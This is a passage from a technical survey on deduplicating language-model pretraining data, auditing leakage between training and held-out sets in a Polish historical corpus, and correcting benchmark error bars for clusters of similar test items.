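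Penedo and colleagues propose that removing more duplicates stops helping because most of the benefit comes from removing very large clusters, with hundreds of thousands of pages, that appear in every snapshot. RefinedWeb's examples include filler text written for search engines and licences that differ only in a name. Penedo and colleagues suspect that removing copies does harm when a text has fewer than about 100 of them, because text without a match in any other snapshot tends to be worse.

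Keeping one page per web address deleted 71.5% of the tokens left after deduplication within snapshots, so most of that text came from repeat crawls of the same addresses. A page with many matches is therefore mainly one that stayed online, and only sometimes one that other sites copied, which makes "copies" a slightly misleading word for the removed pages. It seems plausible that useful pages stay online longer than spam.

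The order of processing also matters. The program processed snapshots from newest to oldest, so the text kept from 2013 consists of pages that never reappeared in later snapshots. The experiment compares these pages with ones that did reappear, but only within that one snapshot, and it does not test the text kept from recent snapshots.

Keeping the most recent copy of each page also makes a collection newer. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) did this, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. Deduplication can also change the mix of topics, as in CuraWeb, where it reduced the share of science and mathematics.

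Penedo and colleagues used the poor text to design filters. They compared over 50 statistics between the two deduplicated versions of the 2013 snapshot and looked for values typical of the worse one. For example, the worse version had more documents in which few lines end with a punctuation mark. Three filters built this way removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point. Hugging Face adds that better filters might make deduplication across snapshots less harmful by removing the poor pages it leaves behind.

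### Too short a run to see repetition

The main experiment could hardly detect harm from repetition across snapshots. Its sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of the 20 trillion left after deduplication within snapshots, so a page found in all 96 snapshots would appear in it only 1.7 times on average. In a sample of the same size from the original 36 trillion tokens, a template with 300,000 copies would appear about 2,900 times. Deduplicating within snapshots cuts that template to about one copy per snapshot, so it would appear in the sample only once or twice.

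So at this scale, there was little repetition left for deduplication across snapshots to remove, and nearly all of its effect was to change the mix of text. The experiment is good evidence that the new mix was worse, but it provides little evidence about how deduplication would affect training on all 20 trillion tokens, where a model would see some pages 96 times.

Penedo and colleagues point out the problem themselves by simulating an extreme case, with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a sample of one billion tokens, almost every document was unique, although each had 100 copies in the full collection. Most documents appeared several times only when the sample reached a trillion tokens.

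### Popular text and repeated text

A later study, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), separates the two effects. It uses DCLM-baseline, a collection of 3.8 trillion tokens that a quality classifier rated as the best tenth of a larger web collection, and which still contains many duplicates. Fang and colleagues drew samples in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each. MMLU is a test of exam questions with four answer choices, so guessing gives about 25%.

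| How the sample was drawn | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| At random after deduplicating the whole collection | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Groups of duplicates kept or dropped whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |

Both random samples contain few repeats, because each is less than 4% of the original collection. But in the sample drawn without deduplication, a document with ten copies is ten times as likely to be included as a document with one, and this sample did better. The third row supports the same reading, because it leaves out over 96% of the documents based only on how often they recur and still matches or beats a random sample on the 22 tasks.

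In the last row, the sample contains the duplicates themselves, and the score falls by ten points. Repetition is the most likely cause, although the mix of documents may also have changed because larger groups had a better chance of selection. Copying can therefore be a useful sign of which documents to choose, even though training on the copies is harmful.

The result is also relevant to Hugging Face's remark about better filters, because DCLM-baseline had already gone through a strong quality filter and the number of copies still carried information about quality. However, each row seems to come from a single model, and the large gaps on MMLU may partly reflect whether a model had just begun to do better than guessing. Contamination could also contribute, since websites copy exam questions from one another.

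Repeating a whole dataset a few times is less harmful than repeating a small part of it many times. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as new text. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline. One pass over fresh text gave a score of 0.550, and ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorization, raised the score for repeated text to 0.523. This was lower than the score for fresh text but higher than the score for one pass over a larger, less filtered collection.

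### The cost of repeating a tenth of the data

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much training compute repeated documents waste. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated selection of educational pages from FineWeb. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a pool of documents that each appeared R times. The pool shrank as R grew, so it would hold 1% of the training text if R were 10, for example, and 0.01% if R were 1,000.

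They measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on 150 million tokens that were in neither part of the training data. The loss rose most at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

A pool repeated only a few times is almost as good as new text. A tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity once memorized. A pool between these extremes takes much more capacity to memorize and appears often enough to distort what the model learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear regression with duplicated rows, so the pattern does not depend on the design of language models.

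A few percent more loss matters more than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. The researchers fitted a curve to the models trained without repetition and used it to estimate how much computing would have reached the same loss. For the largest model in its worst setting, 67% of the computing would have been enough, so repetition had wasted a third. For the smallest model, it had wasted 19%. If the repeated tenth of the data had merely been useless, the waste would have been about 10%, so the repeats must have done harm. These figures are uncertain because the curve was fitted to six models and each setting was run once.

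### Repetition in larger models

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on limited text in their study comparing how translations and other altered texts change a model's parameters. They drew documents at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so small pools meant many repeats. The models again had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Small pools barely affected the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size.

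The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large also repeated the same pool ten times as often. This result therefore does not yet show that larger models are more sensitive to a given number of repeats. Either way, a developer's trial with a small model may show no harm from a pool that will limit the large model's performance.

Kazdan and colleagues summarize the effect as a loss of independent documents. Let n be the number of documents a model trains on, K the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ a number from 0 to 1 for how similarly two documents with the same meaning change the model's parameters. The effective number of documents is then roughly

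n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With ten million documents and one million meanings, a model with ρ = 0.1 gets the benefit of about five million independent documents, while a more capable model with ρ = 0.9 gets the benefit of only one million. Measurements on translations suggest that ρ rises with capability, so semantic duplicates would act more like exact ones as models become more capable.

The training runs do not test that last step, because all their repeats were exact copies. Models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates were too expensive to train. Kazdan and colleagues call exact copies a worst case. They also found a further reason for caution in synthetic text. In a collection of 44 million documents written by language models, similarity between neighbours began to rise sharply at about a tenth of the size at which it did in web text.

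The 2026 studies and FineWeb both found that removing huge clusters helps a lot and that seeing a page once or twice does little harm. Their findings differ for medium-sized clusters. Penedo and colleagues would keep texts with fewer than about 100 copies as they are, but the 344-million-parameter model suffered most at roughly that many repeats. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' data, larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats, although this trend cannot continue indefinitely.

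The disagreement only matters in a training run long enough to use most of the copies, and nobody has made the FineWeb comparison at that length. The measures also differ, since FineWeb used benchmark scores, which depend heavily on text quality, while the 2026 studies used loss on held-out pages from the same collection.

### Keeping some of the copies

If copies signal quality but repetition does harm, a developer can treat finding duplicates and deciding how many to keep as separate steps.

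*SoftDedup* deletes nothing and has no similarity threshold. It first counts sequences of four tokens in the whole collection, which gives an estimate of how probable each token is after the three before it. The commonness of a document x with N tokens is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

p(x) = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

Each copy of a text raises the counts of the sequences in it, so text that recurs often has high commonness (p). The method samples each document with a weight proportional to (1/p)^T, where T controls how strongly it favours uncommon text. A document with p = 0.05 gets four times the weight of one with p = 0.2 when T = 1, and twice the weight when T = 0.5. To save work, the program sorts the documents into 20 groups by commonness and gives each group one weight. In the main experiment, the highest weight was ten times the lowest.

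*SoftDedup* trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of RedPajama, another collection based on Common Crawl. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% without reweighting, 37.4% with a version deduplicated by MinHash, and 38.6% with reweighting. The MinHash version was better on two tests of factual knowledge. It also lacked short documents, so the differences in accuracy may not come only from how duplicates were handled. On collections that MinHash had already cleaned, models trained with reweighting reached the same perplexity in 26% to 39% fewer steps.

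This seems to contradict FineWeb, since *SoftDedup* favours unusual text and FineWeb's unmatched pages were poor. One likely explanation is that RedPajama's makers had already filtered for quality, so fewer of its unusual documents were junk. Commonness also differs from the number of copies, since an original page written in stock phrases scores high too.

Fang and colleagues ranked each document in DCLM-baseline by its quality classifier score and by its number of duplicates, then used the worse of the two ranks to determine how many copies to keep.

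| Rule | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each top document | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Up to four copies, more for better documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Four copies of each top document | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |

Here the collection held 27 times as much text as the model needed, so there was no reason to repeat any of it. The graded rule did best when the collection held only twice as much text as needed. The number of copies to keep therefore depends on how much good text is available.

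Other developers set the number by recurrence alone. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, keeps one document per group and gives it a weight that grows with the size of the group but levels off for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar rule to passages, keeping more copies as a passage recurs, up to about 33 occurrences, and then reducing the number towards one. It keeps fewer copies of longer passages, and only one copy of any passage above a set length. Both rules are based on the assumption, shared by Penedo and colleagues, that moderate repetition is a good sign and extreme repetition a bad one, but no general law determines either peak.

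Deduplicating a collection in separate parts also limits the number of copies, intentionally or not. *Olmo 3* first removed exact duplicates across its whole collection, which eliminated 66% of the documents. It then ran MinHash separately on 32 parts and removed 24% of the rest. If near-duplicates were spread randomly across the parts, MinHash would catch only one in 32 isolated pairs, while a cluster of 10,000 pages would shrink to about 32, one per part. The result resembles FineWeb's deduplication within snapshots, except that *Olmo 3* also removed exact copies from repeat crawls.

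### Drawing a test set from such a collection

Holding out test data requires more care when a training set keeps copies on purpose. FineWeb's deduplication runs within each snapshot, so copies of a page can remain in other snapshots. If a developer holds out a small random share of FineWeb, almost every held-out page that occurs in several snapshots will have a copy in training.

A group split based on matches across all snapshots avoids this, and the developer can then decide separately how many copies to keep in training. *Fine PT-PT Web*'s software makes this easier because it can keep every duplicate and label it with its group. However, it forms the groups separately for each source collection, so finding copies in different collections requires another search.

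Some of the studies of repetition took precautions of this kind. Chudnovsky and colleagues set their test documents aside before choosing text to repeat. For its perplexity tests, *SoftDedup* deleted training samples that shared more than 50 tokens with a test sample. Penedo and colleagues deliberately left overlap in place for one comparison, which measured perplexity on text from many sources to see which kinds FineWeb covers well. Low perplexity there can come from copies as well as similar text, so those figures measure FineWeb's coverage, not how well a model would do on new documents.

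## Wieszcz-XIX: checking a held-out set after deduplication

Copies of test documents may remain in the training set even after deduplication. Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher, found dozens of them while auditing *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 for training language models without later material.

The corpus has 294,369 documents and about 3.1 billion words. Nearly all the documents are scans from the Internet Archive, an online library, and 94% of these scans are issues of periodicals. The other 2,714 documents are literary works from Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library whose transcriptions have no scanning errors but use modern spelling.

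### Why deduplication removed so little

Kocur ran MinHash on five-word sequences with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 and kept the longest document in each cluster. This removed only 418 documents, which made up 0.225% of the bytes. Many were repeated uploads of the same scan, or newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers.

Such a small number can mean that a collection has few copies or that the search missed them. Collections do differ in how many copies they contain. For example, *From Zero to Hero* (2026) used MinHash to remove 22.4% of an Armenian corpus but only 0.9% of a Russian one from the same crawler. In the Polish corpus, however, the search was bound to miss some copies.

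The MinHash search used 8 bands of 8 values. By the usual formula, it has a 0.77 probability of proposing a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and a 0.99 probability at a similarity of 0.9. It therefore misses almost a quarter of the pairs right at the 0.8 threshold. *From Zero to Hero* observed this element of chance by running two programs with the same settings on the same 100,000 documents. Groups that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for groups that only one found.

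Scanning errors hide more copies. Kocur corrected a sample of passages by hand and found errors in 4.71% of the words, not counting passages too garbled to correct. If errors fall independently in two scans of one text, a five-word sequence survives in both with probability 0.953^10, or 0.62. The scans then share 62% of their sequences, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.62/(2 − 0.62), or about 0.45, far below the threshold. This is a rough estimate because real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more sequences intact.

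### A short document inside a long one

Jaccard similarity also misses a document that someone has copied whole into a longer one. Containment, the share of one document's sequences that also occur in another, detects this case. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it depends on which document's sequences are being checked, so a notice reprinted in a newspaper can have full containment in the newspaper even though almost none of the newspaper's sequences occur in the notice.

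*LSH Ensemble* (2016) gives the conversion between the two measures. If document A has a sequences, document B has b, and the containment of A in B is c, then

J = c / (b/a + 1 − c)

The table applies this to a document with 100 sequences, all of which also occur in a longer document. The last column uses the settings of the Polish search.

| Sequences in the longer document | Containment | Jaccard similarity | Chance that the search proposes the pair |
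|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 77% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | below one in ten million |

At a threshold of 0.8, the search can match a document copied in full into a longer one only if the longer document has at most 25% more sequences than the copied one.

A fixed-size MinHash signature only estimates Jaccard similarity, so it doesn't solve this. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* showed that estimating containment requires a sample that grows with the document. *LSH Ensemble* groups documents by size and converts the containment threshold into a Jaccard threshold for each size range. *INFUSER* (2026) added this kind of search to an ordinary MinHash check because its training samples were much shorter than the passages it compared them with. Neither search found a match at 0.8 or above.

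When the held-out set is small, a program can compute containment exactly. It stores the held-out documents' sequences (about 30 million for 1% of the Polish corpus), then reads the training text once and marks each stored sequence it finds there.

### Returning documents to training

Kocur drew 1% of each source's documents at random, 2,944 in total, and measured the share of each document's sequences that occurred anywhere in the training set. This share, called containment, was at least 0.9 for 51 documents and reached 0.998. The 51 were a book that two libraries had scanned and newspaper issues that also appeared under a neighbouring library identifier. The newspaper copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just too low for the earlier search to find them.

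Because the held-out documents were a random sample, the 51 suggest that about 5,100 documents in the whole corpus have nearly all their text elsewhere in it, about twelve times as many as deduplication had removed. This hardly matters for training, since they make up less than 2% of the documents.

Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more into the training set and measured again. The highest containment was now 0.896. After a second batch of moves it was 0.495, and the procedure stopped. In total, 180 documents went back to training, which left 2,764 in the held-out set.

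The second batch was necessary because each returned document adds text to the training set. Suppose two held-out issues of a newspaper, A and B, share 80% of their sequences, and only A also has a copy in training. B may pass the first measurement, but once A moves to training, B's containment rises to at least 0.8. The value of 0.896 must have arisen this way, since every document still held out had scored below 0.5 in the first measurement.

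Dropping the matching test documents, as *PhreshPhish* did with its web pages, takes only one round because the training set stays the same. Returning them to the training set takes longer but loses no text. Either way, the builder has to finish before training starts, or at least before anyone reports a score.

A cutoff of 0.5 is easy to justify for books. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) used the same value for overlap in five-word sequences between scanned books. Copies scored close to 100% and different books close to 0%, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. The cutoff is harder to justify for newspapers because they repeat advertisements, timetables and official notices. An issue can reach 0.5 through small pieces shared with a hundred other issues, without being a copy of any of them.

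Tracking the order of the matches would separate the two cases. In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) look for chains of matching sequences that appear in the same order and with about the same spacing in both texts. On a deliberately hard benchmark, this method distinguished copied passages from similar text almost perfectly, whereas counting shared sequences did badly on long scientific papers. But their benchmark treats a document with its passages shuffled as a non-match. A model could still learn most of a test document from a shuffled copy, so the plain count is the more cautious choice for a split.

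### What a simpler split would have done

If users don't supply their own split, Kocur's training program sorts the files by name, joins them into one long text and holds out the last 1%. The file names start with a code for the source, so everything from Wolne Lektury comes at the end. On this corpus, the held-out part would contain all 2,714 Wolne Lektury documents (73.8% of the held-out bytes) and 113 scans, so the model would train only on scans.

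Kocur estimated the effect without training a model this way, by scoring the finished models on each source separately. Their loss was 0.143 to 0.158 nats per token higher on Wolne Lektury than on the scans (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which makes perplexity 15% to 17% higher. The gap in loss is about 70% of the improvement from one model size to the next. These models had seen other Wolne Lektury texts in training, so a model trained only on scans would probably do worse.

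The order reverses when loss is measured per byte, because the model's tokens cover more letters in clean text. The largest model scores 1.091 bits per byte on Wolne Lektury and 1.150 on the scans. The simpler split could therefore make the same model look worse or better, depending on the unit.

A check for copies would probably have missed this, because one source was held out entirely. Duplicates within that source can't cross the split, and its modern spelling hides most of its matches with the scans.

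The copies themselves would have changed the measured loss much less. At the end of training, the largest model's loss was 0.067 nats lower on training text than on held-out text. If the loss on the 180 returned documents, 6% of the original held-out set, had been lower by the same amount, the average would have fallen by about 0.004 nats, which is less than the measurement's margin of error of 0.012. This rough calculation applies to models that saw each document only twice. The same copies could matter far more in a test of facts from particular articles.

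### Whether the remaining documents are typical

Removing documents from a test set can make it less like the corpus. Here the effect differed between the sources.

| Source | Drawn | Returned | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | 2,917 | 173 (6%) | 2,744 |
| Wolne Lektury | 27 | 7 (26%) | 20 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be an accident. One possible reason is that a literary library may offer a poem both on its own and as part of a collection. The combined score hardly changes, because Wolne Lektury supplies only about 1% of the held-out tokens, but the score for Wolne Lektury alone now depends on 20 documents.

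Whether the test also became harder depends on why the removed documents had copies. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. Dropping the leaked questions recovered the clean score when they were chosen at random. When they were mostly hard ones, dropping them left a test that was too easy, and correcting the score required estimating how the model would have answered them without the leak.

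Whether a newspaper was scanned twice has little to do with how predictable its text is, so removing the 51 closest matches should do little harm. The other 129 returned documents had a containment between 0.5 and 0.9. If many of them were full of recurring notices, they were probably easy to predict, and the remaining test set is slightly harder to predict than the corpus.

One way to check is to remove the same number of items at random, many times, and compare the scores, as *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) did for spoken question-answering tests. If removing the leaked items lowers the score more than removing random ones, the model was doing unusually well on the leaked items, but they may just have been easy. To rule that out, a builder can score the removed documents with a model that never trained on the corpus, as Larson and Leach did with their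 scanned pages.

A group split could avoid some of the pruning by putting both scans of an issue in the test set. But recurring advertisements might link most of the newspapers into one component.

### Editions with different spelling

Measuring containment of word sequences can't identify two texts as editions of the same work if their spelling differs too much. Much Polish print from before 1918 has *komisya* where modern editions have *komisja*. If two editions spell one word in five differently, only 33% of their five-word sequences match, so a test with a cutoff of 0.5 doesn't flag the pair. Scanning errors reduce the overlap further. *Wieszcz-XIX* acknowledges that a held-out work may have another edition in training.

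In noisy text, finding a match is stronger evidence than finding none. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) makes this point about machine transcriptions of a Russian rocket pioneer's archive, since reading errors easily break up a shared passage but almost never create one. A search for shared runs of twelve words still found 376 matching pairs of files, and in 353 of them the two files had different titles in the catalogue.

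A builder who knows where each document came from can measure how much a word-based search misses. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 262,276 Reddit posts, of which 113,081 were altered versions of others. Under a random split, MinHash flagged 29.1% of the test posts. Tracing each version back to its original showed that 50.2% of the test posts were related to a training post, including 30.0% of those MinHash had not flagged. Nearly all the posts MinHash flagged were related to a training post, but it found fewer than three fifths of the related posts.

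Old books have no such record, but author and title can partly replace it. *Cleaning Dirty Books* compares books only with others by the same author and allows for variations in the title. A builder could also modernize the spelling in a temporary copy of the text before searching, or use an embedding model trained on noisy scans, like the one for NEWS-COPY.

### The audit record

A dataset builder should publish enough about the split for others to judge how much leakage remains. The most useful item is the distribution of similarity between each test document and its nearest neighbour in training. Lavertu and colleagues plot this distribution for all three of their splits, with a line at the threshold. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares each of its 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 pieces of video subtitles on four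 similarity measures. It reports that no test question reaches 0.8 on any of them.

Counts by band make the distribution easier to check. For the Polish corpus they would start like this:

| Containment in training | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 51 | returned |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 129 | returned |
| Below 0.5 | 2,764 | kept |

The last band needs to be divided further, because a test set with three documents just under 0.5 is cleaner than one with 300. Reporting the containment in the single closest training document would also help, because it distinguishes a half-copied article from a patchwork of stock phrases.

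Someone should then read examples from each band. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) searched a synthetic training corpus for benchmark questions and flagged 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but inspection showed that all of them were false. For *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of about a million scanned volumes from Harvard's library, reviewers read 100 random groups of suspected duplicates and found 97% correct. The sample should also include pairs just below the cutoff, where the missed copies are.

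The record should also list what the builder couldn't check. Boulila and colleagues list shared authors, discussion threads and dates, any of which could still connect their training and test posts. Kocur publishes the identifiers of all documents on both sides of the split and the settings of each step, so anyone with a measure that ignores spelling can repeat the audit.

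## GPQA, MMLU-Pro and other benchmarks: similar items inside one test set

A test set can share nothing with the training data and still contain many items that resemble each other. A model tends to get similar items right or wrong together, so the test provides less information than the same number of unrelated items would. The score may be correct on average, but error bars that treat the items as independent are too narrow, and a lead of two or three points over another model may be chance.

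### The design effect

Suppose a test has n items in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group. If each result has variance v, the total for a group has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρv. For unrelated items, the variance would be only mv. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

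Dividing the number of test items, n, by the design effect gives the effective number of independent items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends this correction for safety tests, whose writers often produce many prompts from a few templates.

If a test has 1,000 items in groups of five, with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.8, and a model's accuracy is 70%, two items from the same group have the same result 92% of the time, compared with 58% for unrelated items. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the test is as precise as one with about 238 independent items. The standard error rises from √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 points, to √(0.7 × 0.3/238), or 3.0 points. The 95% interval widens from 67–73% to 64–76%.

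If the groups differ in size, m becomes the average size of the group containing a randomly chosen item, so larger groups count for more. With ρ = 1, the effective number of items is then the same as the effective number of groups calculated for Doc2Dial.

### Clustered standard errors

In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance, and it differs between models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for the same problem and which take the correlation directly from the results. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score, then

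SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. A pair raises the standard error if both answers are right or both are wrong, because the product is positive, and lowers it if only one is right, because the product is negative. If all items in each group have the same result, the standard error is about what it would be with one item per group.

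Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
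| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The correction matters a great deal for DROP and hardly at all for RACE-H, although both benchmarks group questions by passage. Even semantic duplicates can add information. In MGSM, the ratio implies ρ of about 0.28, so ten translations of a problem provide almost as much information as three independent problems.

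Several answers to the same question also form a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates clustered intervals from benchmark results, attributes Miller's threefold increase to such repeated answers. But Miller measured that increase on different questions about shared passages.

The choice of groups depends on what the score should generalize to. Miller treats the items as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. The passages are the right groups for DROP because a new version would have new passages. If a test has fixed school subjects, a new version would cover the same ones, so the subjects don't need to be treated as groups. The method also needs more than a handful of groups to estimate how much results vary between them.

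Miller compares two models on the same test by applying the formula to the difference between their scores on each item. When both models fail the same group of items, the differences are zero, so difficulty that affects both equally cancels out.

Accounting for similar questions can remove apparent differences between top models. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 multiple-choice questions about machine maintenance, generated from only 118 expert rules. Treating each rule as one observation widened the 95% intervals from ±1.3 to ±4.1 points, a factor of 3.2. A ranking by head-to-head wins, with intervals from resampling individual questions, had put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, but tests that grouped questions by rule could not separate any of the top three models. The paper gives an effective sample size of about 130 questions, but the wider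 intervals imply about 500, which fits the variation between rules better.

### Choosing items that are not neighbours

The alternative to correcting the error bars is to delete similar items. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, mainly to make testing cheaper. They used four benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems).

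They computed an embedding for each item and linked any two items closer than a threshold. They then looked for a maximum independent set, the largest set of items with no link between any two of them. If xᵢ is 1 for a kept item and 0 for a deleted one, the program maximizes the sum of all xᵢ, subject to

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1

for every linked pair. This keeps more than a rule of one item per connected component would. In a chain where A is linked to B and B to C, the component rule keeps one item, while the maximum independent set keeps A and C.

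Finding the set is NP-hard, but an exact solver needed only 30 to 120 seconds for 1,000 items. A faster approximate method repeatedly keeps the item with the fewest links and deletes the items linked to it. In the recommended configuration, it kept at most four fewer items than the exact solver.

The threshold was a percentile of the distances between all pairs, and even the strictest setting linked the closest 10% of them. With 1,000 items, that gives each item about 100 neighbours on average. Most of these neighbours must be questions on related topics rather than near-duplicates.

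Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend linking the closest fifth. The table compares the resulting subsets with random subsets of the same size, using the published results of 66 models. Rank correlation measures how well a subset preserves the order of the models, where 1 means the order is unchanged. Score error is the average change in a model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items kept | Rank correlation | Same, random subset | Score error | Same, random subset |
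|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Removing similar items largely preserves the model rankings, but no better than random deletion does, and it preserves the scores less well than the rankings. High rank correlations are easy to get here because the models differ widely in ability, scoring from 17% to 80% on GPQA. The top of the ranking is less stable. At the strictest setting, a subset and its full benchmark shared about four of their top five models, averaged over all configurations.

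The scores shift because the method changes the mix of items. In one version of the MMLU-Pro subset, mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4% of the questions, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. Kjorvezir and colleagues see the more even coverage as a benefit, and the method achieves it without subject labels. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether the original proportions were deliberate.

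Deleting more items makes the results worse. When the program linked 95% of all pairs, about 11 items remained on average. The rank correlation fell to 0.67, and the score error rose to 12.2 points, compared with 9.7 for random subsets.

### Whether neighbours give the same results

Deletion loses little if neighbours are interchangeable. To test this, Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each deleted item with its nearest kept neighbour and counted how many of the 66 models got both right or both wrong. They then repeated the count, replacing the neighbour with a random item from the same subject that was equally difficult, meaning that about the same share of models had solved it.

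| Benchmark | Same result, neighbour | Same result, matched random item |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Closeness in embedding space added almost nothing once subject and difficulty were the same. The difficulty of neighbouring items was only weakly correlated, at 0.10 to 0.21 across the four benchmarks.

Matching by difficulty makes this a strict test. If similar items are equally hard, a model's results on them are correlated, and the design effect should include that correlation whatever its cause. Still, the low correlations in difficulty suggest that any one pair of neighbours has little in common. The experiment also can't show that true near-duplicates are independent, because it linked items so loosely.

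An earlier study, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024), also found that similar text does not reliably predict similar results. It compared models' results across the items of four other benchmarks and found more correlation than chance would produce. Similar wording clearly explained the correlation only in a news summarization test. In ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the correlation was related to annotators' explanations of why a model had failed, such as an inability to add numbers. Two questions about different subjects can require the same addition, and an embedding of their text may not reveal this.

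Ailem and colleagues grouped items by the models' results, then either kept one item per group or reweighted the items. This moved some models by up to five places in the ranking, though part of the movement may be noise from using fewer items.

### Deleting or correcting

In the example with 200 groups of five, keeping one item per group leaves 200 independent items and a standard error of 3.2 points. Keeping all 1,000 items and correcting the error bars gives a standard error of 3.0 points at ρ = 0.8 and 2.1 points at ρ = 0.3. The two approaches are equally precise only at ρ = 1, when the extra items add no information. Deleting items from equal-sized groups after the results exist therefore never makes the score more precise.

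Deletion makes more sense when each item is expensive to run. At ρ = 0.8, it saves four fifths of the cost and raises the standard error by only 0.2 points. A random sample of 200 items would have a larger standard error, about 4.1 points, because it would include several items from some groups and none from others. The results on GPQA and the other benchmarks differ because the neighbours there had much less in common. For such loosely related items, a random sample is easier to choose and keeps the scores closer to those on the full test.

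A group of near-duplicates that is large by accident can distort the score itself. If a test has 900 unrelated items and 100 copies of one more, a model that fails the copied item loses ten percentage points. Clustered standard errors would widen the interval but not change the score. The developer can delete the extra copies or give each of the 100 copies a weight of 1/100, much as Allamanis suggested for training files. Weighting keeps the information in copies that differ slightly. In *DiagnosticIQ*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.4% when all questions have equal weight and 75.9% when the weight is spread equally across rules. If users ask one question 100 times as often as the others, the copies should keep their full weight.

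It is best to delete accidental copies before publishing a benchmark. After publication, a developer can correct the official score's error bars but leave the score itself unchanged so that it stays comparable.

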